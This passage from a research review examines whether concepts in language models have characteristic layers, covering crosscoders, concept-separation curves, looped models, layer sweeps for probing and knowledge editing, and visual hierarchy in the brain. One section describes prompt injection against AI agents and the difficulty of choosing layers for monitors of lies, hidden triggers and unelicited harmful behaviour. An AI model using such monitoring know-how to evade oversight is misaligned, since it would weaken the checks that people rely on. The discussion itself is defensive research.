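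Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, re-tested the idea on six models and reproduced much of it. The normal layer order solved 28% of maths questions. For 72% of the questions, at least one layer sequence from a fixed list of 100 worked, but picking that sequence requires knowing the answer. In a fairer comparison, the five best sequences solved 43% of questions and five random samples from the unmodified model solved 37%. With a prompt that prevented formatting errors, the router's first choice was always the normal order.

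The sequences that corrected an answer were also fragile. When one contained several changes, undoing a single change broke the correction 45–67% of the time, depending on the model. The flexible region also covers only part of the model. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, accuracy collapsed when Westerhoff and colleagues skipped or repeated a block that straddled layer 6, and skipping became roughly harmless only after layer 25.

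These experiments show that a model can often reach the right answer without a particular layer, which would also happen if several layers could each do the whole computation. None of the experiments tracked a concept across layers.

### One feature at many layers

To follow a concept across layers, researchers have to decide when a feature at layer 10 is the same as one at layer 11. They usually train each sparse autoencoder on a single layer, so features from different layers come from separate dictionaries with no built-in match. Two newer tools learn features for all layers together, using different definitions of "the same feature".

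Lawson and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the residual stream from all layers, mostly in Pythia models. Each feature is a fixed direction that can be active at one or more layers. On a single token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer could change from token to token. The researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

They measured this with the variance of the layer number, weighted by how active the feature is at each layer. Over many tokens, the average variance within a feature was 54–88% of the total variance over all features. For one feature on one token, it was only about 1–10%. If activity were spread evenly over a 24-layer model, the total variance would be about 48, so a feature's layers would have a standard deviation of 5 to 6.5 layers over all tokens, but only about 0.5 to 2 layers on any one token.

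This fits neither view well, because a feature that disappears after a layer or two isn't persistent, and one that appears at different layers on different tokens has no fixed depth. But the method may exaggerate the effect. In the main experiments, only the 32 strongest features counted as active at each layer, so a feature could stop counting as active just because others had grown stronger. It could also seem to vanish when its direction changed. Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to try to correct for changing coordinates. Features then stayed active over more layers on a single token, but the overall results were similar.

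Lindsey and colleagues allow the direction to change. Their crosscoder reads all layers at once and gives each feature one activation for the whole model:

f(x) = ReLU(Σ E_l x_l + b), summed over all layers l

It then reconstructs each layer separately:

reconstruction of x_l = D_l f(x) + b_l

The matrices E_l and D_l belong to layer l, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Two layers share a feature if it is active on the same inputs in both, even if its direction differs between them. The length of a feature's column in D_l measures how strongly it appears at layer l.

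In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most features were strongest at one layer and faded on both sides, often gradually, though many were substantial across most or all layers. They also tried limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. Performance improved fairly steadily as the window widened from one layer to all 18, with no obvious best width. If concepts typically spanned a certain number of layers, performance should have stopped improving once the window was that wide.

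I think this is the best evidence for spread, but part of the spread comes from the crosscoder's design. A crosscoder feature has one activation for all layers and the same profile across layers on every token, so it can't be active at layer 6 on one token and at layer 12 on another. If features move between layers, as Lawson and colleagues found, a crosscoder may turn that movement into one broad profile. The basic version also uses late layers to determine whether a feature is active in early ones, so it can't show where the model first computed the feature.

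Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one, so a single feature can write to many layers.

This can greatly simplify a diagram of the model. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third over a few layers. Separate autoencoders would find 13 features, while a crosscoder should find three. They warn that the simpler causal account probably differs from what the model does.

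### Several peaks in one curve

Henry's study of concept allocation zones is the broadest test on concepts with human names. It covers 35 models from eight families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each concept, Henry recorded the stream at the final token of 250 pairs of contrasting texts and computed the separation at every layer:

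S(l) = ‖mean_A − mean_B‖ / √(½ (tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

Here tr Σ_A is the variance within class A, summed over all coordinates of the vector.

Henry then cut each curve at the low points between its peaks and called each segment a zone. This method always assigns every layer to a zone, so the zones alone can't show that a concept is spread out. For causation in GPT-2-XL, one zone covers all 48 layers.

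The number of peaks is more informative. The second version of the paper, from August 2026, reports an average of 2.20 peaks per concept and model, down from 3.4 in the first version. In Pythia-1.4B, temporal order peaks at 17% of depth and again at 50%. In GPT-2-XL, credibility has a modest peak at 19% and a much larger one at 94%. A search for a single best layer would miss one peak in each case.

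The number of peaks depends on how large a rise must be to count as one. Henry's detector accepts rises as small as 0.5% of the curve's maximum. With a threshold of 10%, the seven concepts in GPT-2-XL have seven peaks in total instead of ten. A dip in the curve also doesn't necessarily mean the concept has faded. In the invented six-layer model, layer 6 halves the separation by adding unrelated material, without changing the distance between the classes.

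The peaks seem to differ in direction as well as height. In 34 cases with both a shallow and a deep peak, Henry compared the concept directions at the two peaks. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept. Identical directions would give 1, and random directions would give about 0.02. Henry can't say whether these are two separate representations or one direction that turns gradually.

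Henry also removed the concept direction at different layers and measured how much the separation fell. The choice of layer made little difference in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models once the concept had formed, but it mattered more in Qwen and Gemma. Henry calls the two patterns redundant and sparse encoding, but the redundant models are also older and handle word positions differently, so the cause could be something else. The Gemma 2 results are especially hard to interpret because removing one direction had only a weak effect, while activation patching recovered the concept almost completely.

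These ablations are partly circular. They remove the same difference between averages that S measures, so the separation at the ablated layer falls automatically, and only the effect that reaches the final layer is informative. In a small behavioural test from a companion paper, removing the directions affected next-token predictions, but removing them at a peak had no more effect than removing them at a matched control. This result is a problem for Henry's zones, though a supporter of the spread view might have expected it.

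Henry had published seven predictions before running the full analysis. Version 2 confirms none of them.

| Prediction | Verdict in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Ablation works best in the middle of a zone | Not supported |
| Concepts come in a consistent order across models | Not supported (version 1: partially supported) |
| More abstract concepts have wider zones | Exploratory, with too few concepts for a test |
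| Late loss of separation depends on how similar the related words are in the output matrix | Not testable, because it assumed a single peak |
| Directions match across models at similar depths | Deferred to other work (version 1: supported) |
| Shallow peaks reflect single words and deep peaks reflect combinations | Not supported |
| The model family determines the number of peaks, and size does not | Indeterminate |

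The failed prediction about order matters most here, because the characteristic-depth view implies a consistent order across models. The median rank correlation between each model's order and the consensus, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.47 in version 1 but is 0.05 in version 2. The version 2 figure takes each concept's depth from the zone with the highest overall score. Using the tallest peak instead raises the correlation to 0.43, and the companion paper found 0.40 with 17 concepts. There may well be a moderate common order, but a result that depends this much on how one picks the peak is a poor guide for choosing a layer.

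The measured depth of a concept also depends on the example texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all of Henry's original pairs. When Henry repeated the analysis on four models with pairs from 14 generators, the order of the broad categories held, but the peak for an individual concept typically moved by about 9% of the network's depth.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Henry's models are all fairly small. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model at the time. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all emotions, with some variation common in neutral text removed. Steering with these vectors changed the model's stated preferences among activities, so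 the vectors have some causal role.

To compare layers, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of emotions at each of 14 evenly spaced layers in the central part of the model. The pattern of similarities, such as fear being close to anxiety and far from joy, was stable over most of that range, particularly from the early-middle to the late layers.

The result describes how the emotion vectors relate to one another. If every vector rotated in the same way between two layers, those relationships would stay the same, but a probe trained on one layer could fail on the other. Sofroniew and colleagues also expect simple word embeddings to show a similar structure, so finding it at a layer doesn't necessarily mean that the model is inferring anyone's emotions there.

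The vectors do respond to different things at different depths. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. The early layers show no clear difference between the doses when the model reads the number, but in later layers the "terrified" vector becomes more active for the overdose. Similarly, early layers respond to an emotion word whether the user claims or denies feeling the emotion, but by the late layers the response to the denied emotion has nearly disappeared.

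A monitor for fear could use a sensible "fear" direction from many depths, but it would detect different things depending on the depth. In early layers it would mostly detect frightening words, and in later layers it would detect frightening situations. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, because layers around there represent the emotion that influences the upcoming text.

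### Models that reuse their layers

Some models make "layer 12" ambiguous in a more basic way. A looped language model runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes three parts: a prelude that turns the text into an input h, a block R that updates a state s repeatedly, and a coda that turns the final state into a prediction. Each pass computes

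s_(t+1) = R(s_t, h)

Suppose the prelude and the coda have two layers each, and a block of four layers runs eight times. The model takes 36 steps with only eight sets of parameters, and layer 3 of the block runs at eight different steps. A researcher can steer one of those steps alone, but editing the layer's weights changes all eight.

Giving depth as a fraction doesn't solve the problem, because the number of passes can vary. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) trains a model with a range of pass counts so that users can choose the number when they run it. In the invented model, the state after the fourth pass is at 50% of depth in an eight-pass run and 90% in a four-pass run. Ordinary models can also be converted into looped ones. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converted OLMo-2 1B, drawing a new random number of passes for each training step.

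*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) examines at which pass eight looped models settle on their answers. But a layer's position inside the block may still be informative. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney and Arroyo (2026) found that in many of the models they studied, each layer in the block converges to its own fixed point, so it eventually produces nearly the same vector on every pass. The blocks also tended to go through stages of inference like those of ordinary models and to repeat them on each pass. A concept in such a model could therefore have a characteristic place within the block and still recur on many passes.

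### One writer and many readers

The main objection to the spread view is that much of the evidence for it could be explained by the model writing the concept at a single site. A concept can stay readable and steerable at layers that play no part in processing it, as negation does in the six-layer model.

The best reply is that later layers alter features as they pass through the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of crosscoder features drift substantially, even across layers where the features remain strong. If later layers left the features alone, their directions would stay the same. When they compared the residual stream before an MLP block with the block's output, they found many features in both, often along different directions. They conclude that the features are "not simply passively relayed".

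The reply shows that many layers write a concept, but they may all be copying it from one source. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that one layer could produce a feature that the next merely amplifies. The copies matter for removing a concept, because deleting the original direction at a late layer can leave a copy in another direction, but they are a distraction when trying to find where the model computes it.

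A researcher could distinguish the two cases by removing what the first layer writes along the concept direction and measuring what later layers contribute. Those contributions should disappear if the later layers only copy the first, but most should remain if they compute the concept independently. Other components sometimes compensate for an ablation, which could make the result harder to interpret.

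Henry's ablations come close to this test, and in the older models they seem to support the objection. If later layers kept writing the concept independently, an early ablation should suppress it less than a late one, because more layers would be left to restore it. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, the choice of layer made little difference. The signal may simply stay where an earlier layer put it, which would make "redundant encoding" a misleading name. The layer matters more in Qwen and Gemma. This could be because later layers write the concept independently or because its direction keeps changing from layer to layer.

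## The view that the right layer must be found by trial

Henry's failed predictions suggest a simpler policy called a layer sweep, in which researchers try a probe or an edit at every layer and keep the layer that scores best. Depth may matter a great deal to how well the method works, but if no theory of where concepts live can predict the best layer, researchers should find it by measurement.

People who hold this view can accept that a model computes simple properties before complicated ones, and that many layers contribute to a concept. They argue that neither fact shows which layer to use, since "somewhere in the middle" can mean ten or fifteen layers of a 32-layer model. For probes, even a good theory would save little work, because a sweep takes only one pass through the model and a handful of probe fits, according to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026).

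### Different models, different depths

The case for measuring rests on how much the best layer varies. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two models that write computer code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. The study covered 58 concepts from the programming language Python and 57 from Rust, such as loops and imports. For each concept, Wilam generated prompts that really use it, and others where the keyword appears without its function, for example the word "for" inside a comment. If A is the set of MLP neurons active on all prompts of the first kind, and B is the set active on all prompts of the second kind, then

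concept fraction = (number of neurons in A but not in B) / (number of neurons in A)

A high fraction means that many of the active neurons respond to the loop rather than to the word.

In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the fraction peaked around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust. In DeepSeek, which has 32, it peaked at layers 6–7 for both languages. These peaks are at 61–68% of depth in Qwen and about 20% in DeepSeek, so relative depth doesn't carry over between the two models either. The concepts with high fractions were largely the same in both, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. Wilam concludes that a list of concepts found in one model is a useful guide to another, but that the layers where they were found are not.

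The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Wilam used the same fixed threshold to count active neurons in both models, so some of the gap may come from differences in activation size at each depth. For six Python keywords in DeepSeek, hardly any neurons passed the threshold before layers 10–12, so the fractions for those keywords at layers 6–7 are unreliable. In Qwen, ablating the concept-specific neurons for four Python keywords had a clearly larger effect than ablating random neurons, with the strongest effects at layers 18–21. There is no such check for DeepSeek's early peak. A probe sweep would have missed Qwen's peak, because probes for 24 of the Python concepts scored between 97.6% and 99.7% at every layer.

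The best depth can vary even within one family of models. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 models to detect hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as true. At one of the two token positions tested, the median best layer was at 68% of depth in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 69% in the 8-billion one and 83% in the 32-billion one. The distance from the final layer was 9, 11 and 11 layers, a measure the paper describes as more stable. In the "stretching effect" in BERT, by contrast, the fraction of depth stayed about the same. The distance from the end still varied across datasets, from 9 to 15 layers at that position and from 3 to 15 at the other.

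Different forms of the same knowledge may also need to be edited at different layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) used causal tracing on general rules, each expressed as a formula, a description and a specific instance. Formulas and descriptions traced mostly to early layers, and instances to middle layers, so the paper's method edits the two groups of layers separately.

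Some of this variation is compatible with concepts having characteristic depths. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* found that the best layer for detecting bias in GPT-2 Small and BERT was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and bias type. The paper attributes this to the bias being tied to particular words, since information about words is strongest in early layers. The variation between the code models is harder to explain this way because the concepts were the same in both.

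A method that predicts the best layer without trying them all would weaken the case for sweeps. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) proposes one based on the geometry of the activations, but claims that it works only for encoder models such as BERT, not for models that generate text.

### One layer for every fact, or a new choice for each?

Choosing a layer takes more work in editing than in probing, because a sweep requires a separate edit for every fact at every layer. Researchers disagree about how much of this work is necessary.

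Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, argue that using one fixed layer per model works nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. They used R-ROME, a revised version of ROME, on three models and five datasets of facts. For each fact, they tried every layer and kept the best result, so no method of choosing one layer per fact could do better with the same editor. They then found the "golden layer", the single layer with the best average over the dataset. The scores below are the share of tokens in the new answer that the edited model predicts correctly.

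| Model | Dataset | Best layer for each fact | One layer for all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ZsRE (short questions) | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| GPT-2 XL | WikiBio (biographies) | 0.890 | 0.826 |
| LLaMA2-7B | ZsRE | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| LLaMA2-7B | WikiBio | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Gemma3-12B | ZsRE | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Gemma3-12B | WikiBio | 0.930 | 0.854 |

The WikiBio gaps for GPT-2 XL and Gemma3 are the largest of all 15 combinations of model and dataset. In six of the 15, the difference was not statistically significant (six in the paper's table, but five in its text).

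The layers in both columns were chosen using the test facts, which nobody could do in practice. Datta and colleagues therefore also chose the golden layer on about a tenth of the facts and tested it on the rest. The layer chosen this way scored 0.007 lower on average, and 0.044 lower at worst, than the layer that was best on the test facts.

They describe golden layers as dependent on the model but largely independent of the data. This holds better for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2 than for Gemma3. In Gemma3, the layer chosen on ZsRE scored only 0.71 on WikiBio, while the layer chosen on WikiBio facts scored 0.85. Averaged over all models and datasets, choosing the layer on a different dataset lowered the score by just 0.018.

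The golden layer also depends on which goal of the edit matters most, and a sweep can't determine that. For GPT-2 XL on ZsRE, layer 19 was best for producing the new answer, layer 17 for producing it when the question was reworded, and layer 29 for answering related questions. Layer 47, the last one, was best for leaving unrelated facts unchanged.

To avoid the sweep, Datta and colleagues propose a shortcut called Layer Gradient Analysis. The gradient of a layer is the direction in which its parameters would have to change to make an answer less likely. For each layer, the method takes the gradient g for the old answer and g′ for the new one, and adds up their dot products over a sample of facts:

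score of layer L = Σ g_L · g′_L

The score is high when both gradients are large and point the same way. The method excludes layers with extreme scores, then picks the highest-scoring layer that remains. On GPT-2 XL, this took about a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the time of a full sweep. Across the three models, the picked layer's overall score on ZsRE was 8.7% higher than the average for three randomly chosen layers. But in LLaMA2, editing the random layers got 95.8% of the new answer's tokens right, against 96.3% for the picked layer. The method also failed in some cases, such as teaching Gemma3 free-form passages, where a simpler gradient-based method chose a much better layer.

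Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, hypothesize the opposite, that different facts are in different layers and an editor should choose layers separately for each edit. Their test is also much harsher, because they check the results only after making 8,000 successive edits to the same model.

HiEdit builds on RLEdit, an earlier method that trains a small network to turn the gradients for a new fact into weight changes. RLEdit changes the same set of matrices for every fact. HiEdit adds a second network that scores the matrices for each fact and allows changes only to the highest-scoring half. During training, this second network gets a reward when changing the selected half works better than changing all the matrices. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.48% over RLEdit across two models, two datasets and four measures.

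Editing fewer matrices might help even if they were chosen at random, so the random baseline is important. Wang and colleagues include one, but the HiEdit results in the same table come from a different version of the editing network. The next table uses one version for both, with results for Llama-3-8B on ZsRE. Specificity is accuracy on unrelated facts, and retention is how well the first edits survive the later ones.

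| Matrices changed per fact | New answer correct | Specificity | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 (RLEdit) | 80.1% | 27.0% | 63.4% |
| 6 at random | 80.1% | 33.6% | 68.0% |
| 6 with the largest gradients | 74.6% | 23.3% | 58.9% |
| 6 chosen by HiEdit | 83.6% | 41.8% | 73.7% |

Choosing matrices at random gives about 45% of HiEdit's gain in specificity and retention. The rest seems to come from choosing well. But choosing matrices for each fact doesn't guarantee success, because picking the six with the largest gradients was worse than picking at random.

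The table doesn't include the best *fixed* set of six, the comparison that would decide the dispute. HiEdit picks layer 13 for over 88% of facts, so a fixed set might do nearly as well. HiEdit also depends on someone else's sweep. Its 12 candidate matrices all come from layers 11–15 and 18–24, a range that Wang and colleagues took from RLEdit because it had worked well there.

The evidence for a simpler way of choosing the layer has a similar gap. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each layer's output would have to change to produce the new fact, divides this by the size of the layer's weights and by how strongly the layer responds to the input, and chooses the layer with the lowest result. In Llama-3-8B, editing this layer worked better than editing a fixed one, and editing its two neighbours as well worked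 better still. But the fixed layer was the one used for ROME, not the best layer found by trying several with the paper's own editor, and editing three layers gives the method more weights in which to store the fact.

*Golden Layers* and *HiEdit* therefore don't contradict each other. Datta and colleagues show that choosing a layer for each fact can add at most 0.08 to the accuracy of the new answer when each edit starts from a fresh model and changes one layer. Wang and colleagues' largest gains on Llama-3-8B are in specificity and retention after thousands of edits, where facts that share the same weights may interfere with each other. Datta and colleagues tested at most ten edits in a row. With layers chosen by their shortcut, accuracy on ZsRE after ten edits was 0.97 in LLaMA2, but in Gemma3 it was only 0.49, down from 0.95 for single edits. Ten facts are a small sample, but the golden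 layer for a single edit may not be the best one for many.

A third comparison shows how much the result can depend on the measure. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) edited facts about images in a model that handles both images and text. They compared three choices of layers: the last three, those with the largest effects in causal tracing, and those selected separately for each input. For the per-input selection, they scored each layer by the change in the log-probability of the new answer across its MLP block, read with the logit lens.

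| What the edit should do | Last three layers | Traced layers | Chosen per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the original question | 94.8 | 95.2 | **96.0** |
| Correct reworded questions | 93.1 | **93.3** | 91.1 |
| Leave unrelated text questions alone | 96.4 | **96.8** | 95.9 |
| Correct related questions about the image | 70.9 | 75.0 | **76.3** |
| Leave unrelated questions about the image alone | **19.8** | 17.4 | 19.7 |

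No method is best on every measure, and most of the differences are small. The clearest is that not using the last three layers raises scores on related questions by four to five points. The paper labels these results as Gemma3, but the first column is identical to its results for InternVL3.5, so it is unclear which model they describe. The per-input method is also limited to the second half of the network, so it still relies on an assumption about depth.

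### Why the winner of a sweep looks too good

A sweep doesn't just find a layer. It also produces a score for that layer, and this score tends to be too high.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe's true accuracy is 80% at every one of them. A researcher tests each layer on 400 examples, which gives each measurement a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 32 measurements will be about 2.07 standard errors above the truth on average:

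80 + 2.07 × 2 ≈ 84.1%

The researcher would then report a "best layer" with an accuracy of about 84%, even though all the layers are equally good. The chance that at least one layer appears to score above 82% is over 99%.

Real sweeps are usually less misleading, because the errors are not independent. Researchers normally test every layer on the same examples, and a mislabelled example will count as an error at most layers. Neighbouring layers also have similar residual streams, so their probes tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors at any two layers have correlation ρ, the expected score of the winner is

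80 + 2.07 × 2 × √(1 − ρ)

This is 82.1% when ρ is 0.75 and 81.3% when it is 0.9. An error that all layers share raises or lowers the whole curve, so only the part of the error that differs between layers affects which one comes out best.

Researchers can remove the bias by choosing the layer on one set of examples and measuring its accuracy on held-out data. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the held-out score, so the expected score in the example returns to 80%. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) divides its data into three parts and tests on each in turn, choosing the layer from the scores on the other two, so that every example is used for testing. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data alone, so the choice can't bias the scores on the evaluation sets.

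How much this matters varies widely. In *Character Information in Language Models*, the highest test score across 12 layers exceeded the held-out one by an average of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives one reason the bias can be small. Its scores change smoothly with depth, and those of the three best candidate layers in each model differed by less than 0.015, so choosing the wrong one among them makes little difference.

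The bias was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of 36 cases, an intermediate layer chosen on test data seemed to beat the model's output, but one chosen on validation data did worse than the output. In 11 cases, the advantage was real. Middle layers can therefore appear to be best only because the layer was chosen on test data.

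Testing whether *any* layer contains a signal calls for a different correction. If none does, testing 49 layers at the usual 5% threshold will produce two or three false alarms on average. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which looks for signs that a question lacks the information needed to answer it, therefore divides the threshold by 49. Its weakest main result still passes easily. Even when a result passes, the best layer's score may be too high, and the paper treats its best-layer scores on new domains as upper bounds.

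Held-out data corrects the chosen layer's score, but when layers tie, as in the six-layer model, chance still decides which one is chosen. Publishing the score for every layer, with error bars, would make this obvious, while reporting only "layer 17, 80%" hides it.

### When there is nothing to measure

Sweeps need labelled outcomes, which is their main limit. To compare layers for a lie detector, a researcher needs examples of the model lying and of it being honest. To compare layers for an edit, they need to know what the edited model should answer.

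Finding the best layer by trial is easy enough for threats that anyone can write examples of. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. The best layer for detecting these instructions differed among eight models, and the paper recommends choosing it for each model using a small set of labelled attacks. Testers can't use this method for a hidden trigger that they haven't found, or for a harmful behaviour that no test has yet elicited from the model, because they can't write the examples it needs.

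Researchers can use a substitute, for example by instructing a model to lie and hoping that the best layer for those lies is also the best for lies it tells without being asked. That assumes the best depth is the same in both cases, and the sweep was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. The assumption can fail even between two datasets of ordinary facts, as when the layer chosen by a sweep on ZsRE scored 0.71 on WikiBio.

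*Knowing When Not to Answer* suggests that this is a serious problem for monitoring. The choice of layer hardly mattered when probes were tested on the same kind of data they had been trained on, since every layer after the token vectors scored between 0.885 and 0.934 (guessing would score 0.5). But on a domain left out of training, only one to four layers in each model came within 0.02 of the best. The choice of layer therefore mattered most for unfamiliar data, where labels for a sweep are hardest to get.

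## Whether the brain builds meaning in strict stages

A researcher who lacks the labels for a layer sweep has to rely on an expectation about where in a network meaning appears. The usual expectation, that simple features come first and meaning later, is older than transformers and owes a lot to research on vision. Neuroscientists have long described the visual system as a chain of areas, each combining the previous area's output into something more abstract. Recordings from the human brain support the increase in abstraction well and the chain less well, although some of the evidence against the chain is weaker than it first appears.

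### The pathway and the recordings

The ventral visual pathway runs from the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, forward along the underside of the temporal lobe. Areas at the back respond to edges and contrasts in small parts of the image, while areas further forward respond to faces, objects or written words. Many of these forward areas lie on or near the fusiform gyrus, a long fold on the underside of the brain.

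Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the brain's currents produce outside the head. Both can follow changes from one millisecond to the next, which is fast enough to time activity along the pathway, but they mix signals from different places in the brain.

Electrodes inside the brain record from a few millimetres of tissue, so they show both when and where activity occurs. Functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, also locates activity well but is far too slow to separate stages that last tens of milliseconds. Doctors implant electrodes only when there is a medical need, usually to find the source of seizures in patients with severe epilepsy. They choose the sites for that purpose, so coverage is patchy and differs from patient to patient. Most studies that use these electrodes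 analyse high-frequency activity, somewhere between 30 and 160 cycles per second, because it follows the firing of nearby neurons.

### What a strict hierarchy predicts

In a strict feedforward hierarchy, each brain area computes more abstract properties from the output of the area before it, without feedback. If the brain works this way, abstraction should rise from area to area. Onset latency, the time from a stimulus to the first reliable brain response of a given kind, should also rise, because an area can't start before its input arrives. *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* (2026), a large study of responses to faces, puts the expected delay at 10 to 30 milliseconds (ms) or more per level.

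The second prediction is more informative, because areas could differ in abstraction even if each got its input directly from early visual cortex, with no chain between them. But it only concerns when responses start. Each area stays active for hundreds of milliseconds, so even in a chain, much of the activity in different areas overlaps.

The debate about timing goes back to 1996, when Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot flashed photographs for 20 ms and asked people whether they contained an animal. Brain responses to photographs with and without animals diverged about 150 ms after the photograph appeared. That left little time for signals to travel back and forth, so researchers used the result to argue for a single fast pass through the hierarchy. Others later argued against the hierarchy, citing reports of even earlier signals and of distant areas that start responding at the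 same time.

Critics of strict hierarchy make three separate claims. The first is that signals about category or meaning appear too early to have come through a slow chain of stages. The second is that brain areas start processing these signals at the same time rather than in series. The third is that information also flows backward, from later areas to earlier ones.

These claims are independent, as an invented example shows. Suppose visual input reaches area A at 70 ms, A passes its result to B, and B passes its result to C, with each step taking 15 ms. C then starts at 100 ms, which is early, but the order is strictly serial. If all three areas instead get their input from a common source and start at 100 ms, they are concurrent, but C starts no earlier than before. If C begins to change the activity in A at 200 ms, there is feedback, even if the first pass was serial.

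### Visual content first, semantic content later

Rong, Gifford and colleagues (2025), in *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain*, found a clear order using EEG recordings of 10 people looking at 16,740 photographs. They represented each photograph by two vectors. One came from a vision network trained to categorise objects. To make the other, they had GPT-4V, which accepts images, write five short descriptions of the photograph, used a language model given only the text to convert each description into a vector, and averaged the five vectors. They then fitted models that predicted the EEG signal at each moment from one vector or the other, and tested the predictions on 200 held-out photographs.

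Predictions from the vision network were most accurate at 110 ms and those from the language model at 365 ms. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 185 to 370 ms. When Rong and colleagues isolated what only the language model could predict, they found two peaks. The first, at 200 ms, was limited to electrodes over the lower sides and back of the head. The second, at 365 ms, also involved electrodes further forward.

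Dividing the signal between the language model and the vision network may not separate what is meaning from what is not. In the public reviews of *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain*, one reviewer objects that vision networks also learn semantic information, especially in some of their layers. Another points out that the two models differ in architecture and training data, and says that in two earlier studies that controlled for both, training on language gave little or no advantage in predicting activity in visual cortex.

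In Rong and colleagues' controls, full descriptions improved the predictions more than the name of the object's category did. Nouns and adjectives from the descriptions helped on their own, but verbs did not. This is some evidence that the language model supplied details about objects and their properties, although still photographs may contain too little action for verbs to matter.

Von Seth, Nicholls and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent connectivity supports higher-level visual and semantic object representations in the brain*, measured meaning with lists of features instead of a language model. The lists contained features that people associate with an object, such as "has stripes" or "is dangerous" for a tiger, and two objects counted as similar in meaning if they shared many features. The researchers then tested when the similarities between MEG responses to 302 pictured objects matched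 the similarities in meaning, and when they matched the similarities in a vision network.

The three lower layers of the vision network matched best at around 100 ms. The top layer matched from about 130 ms, peaking near 250 ms, and the semantic features matched from about 250 ms, first peaking near 350 ms. The semantic peak was reliably later than the peaks for the lower layers but not the peak for the top layer, where the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 124 ms.

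A concept should also generalise across pictures. In another set of MEG recordings, two groups of 16 people saw different pictures of the same 84 objects. Within a group, where everyone saw the same pictures, people's response patterns agreed most at 93 ms. Agreement between the groups was low until about 160 ms and highest at 227 ms. From about 150 ms, people's judgements of how similar the objects were also explained more of the signal than a vision network did. Conceptual content therefore probably doesn't appear before about 150 ms.

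These results show the order in which different kinds of information appear, but they don't show that each kind is processed in a different area. A single area could carry visual information at 110 ms and semantic information at 365 ms, which would be hard to distinguish from a relay between two areas using scalp recordings. Most of the reported times are also for peaks, and an area whose response peaks late may have started responding early.

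Measured onsets can also mislead, because a weak signal takes longer to stand out from noise. Suppose two signals both start at 100 ms and rise steadily for 100 ms, one to a height of 10 and the other to a height of 2. If a signal counts as present once it passes 1, the strong one is detected at 110 ms and the weak one at 150 ms. In the recordings with 84 objects, the MEG signal's best correlation with an early layer of the vision network was 0.33, while its best correlation with people's judgements was 0.16. Semantic signals may therefore seem to start later partly because they are weaker.

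Electrodes inside the brain avoid the problem of working out where a signal comes from. *The reading brain*, a 2026 review, describes recordings from 36 patients in which responses specific to words peaked at about 225 ms towards the back of the left fusiform gyrus and at about 400 ms further forward. The gap is long enough for several processing steps. But these are also peak times, so they don't show that the areas started responding one after another.

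### How early the first signals come

Animal photographs differ from vehicle photographs in colour, texture and contrast, so an early difference in brain responses may reflect the images rather than the categories. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) describes an experiment by VanRullen and Thorpe that controlled for this. Sixteen people looked for animals in some blocks of trials and for vehicles in others, so the same animal photographs served as both targets and distractors. From about 150 ms, EEG responses to these photographs differed depending on what the person was looking for, which differences between images can't explain.

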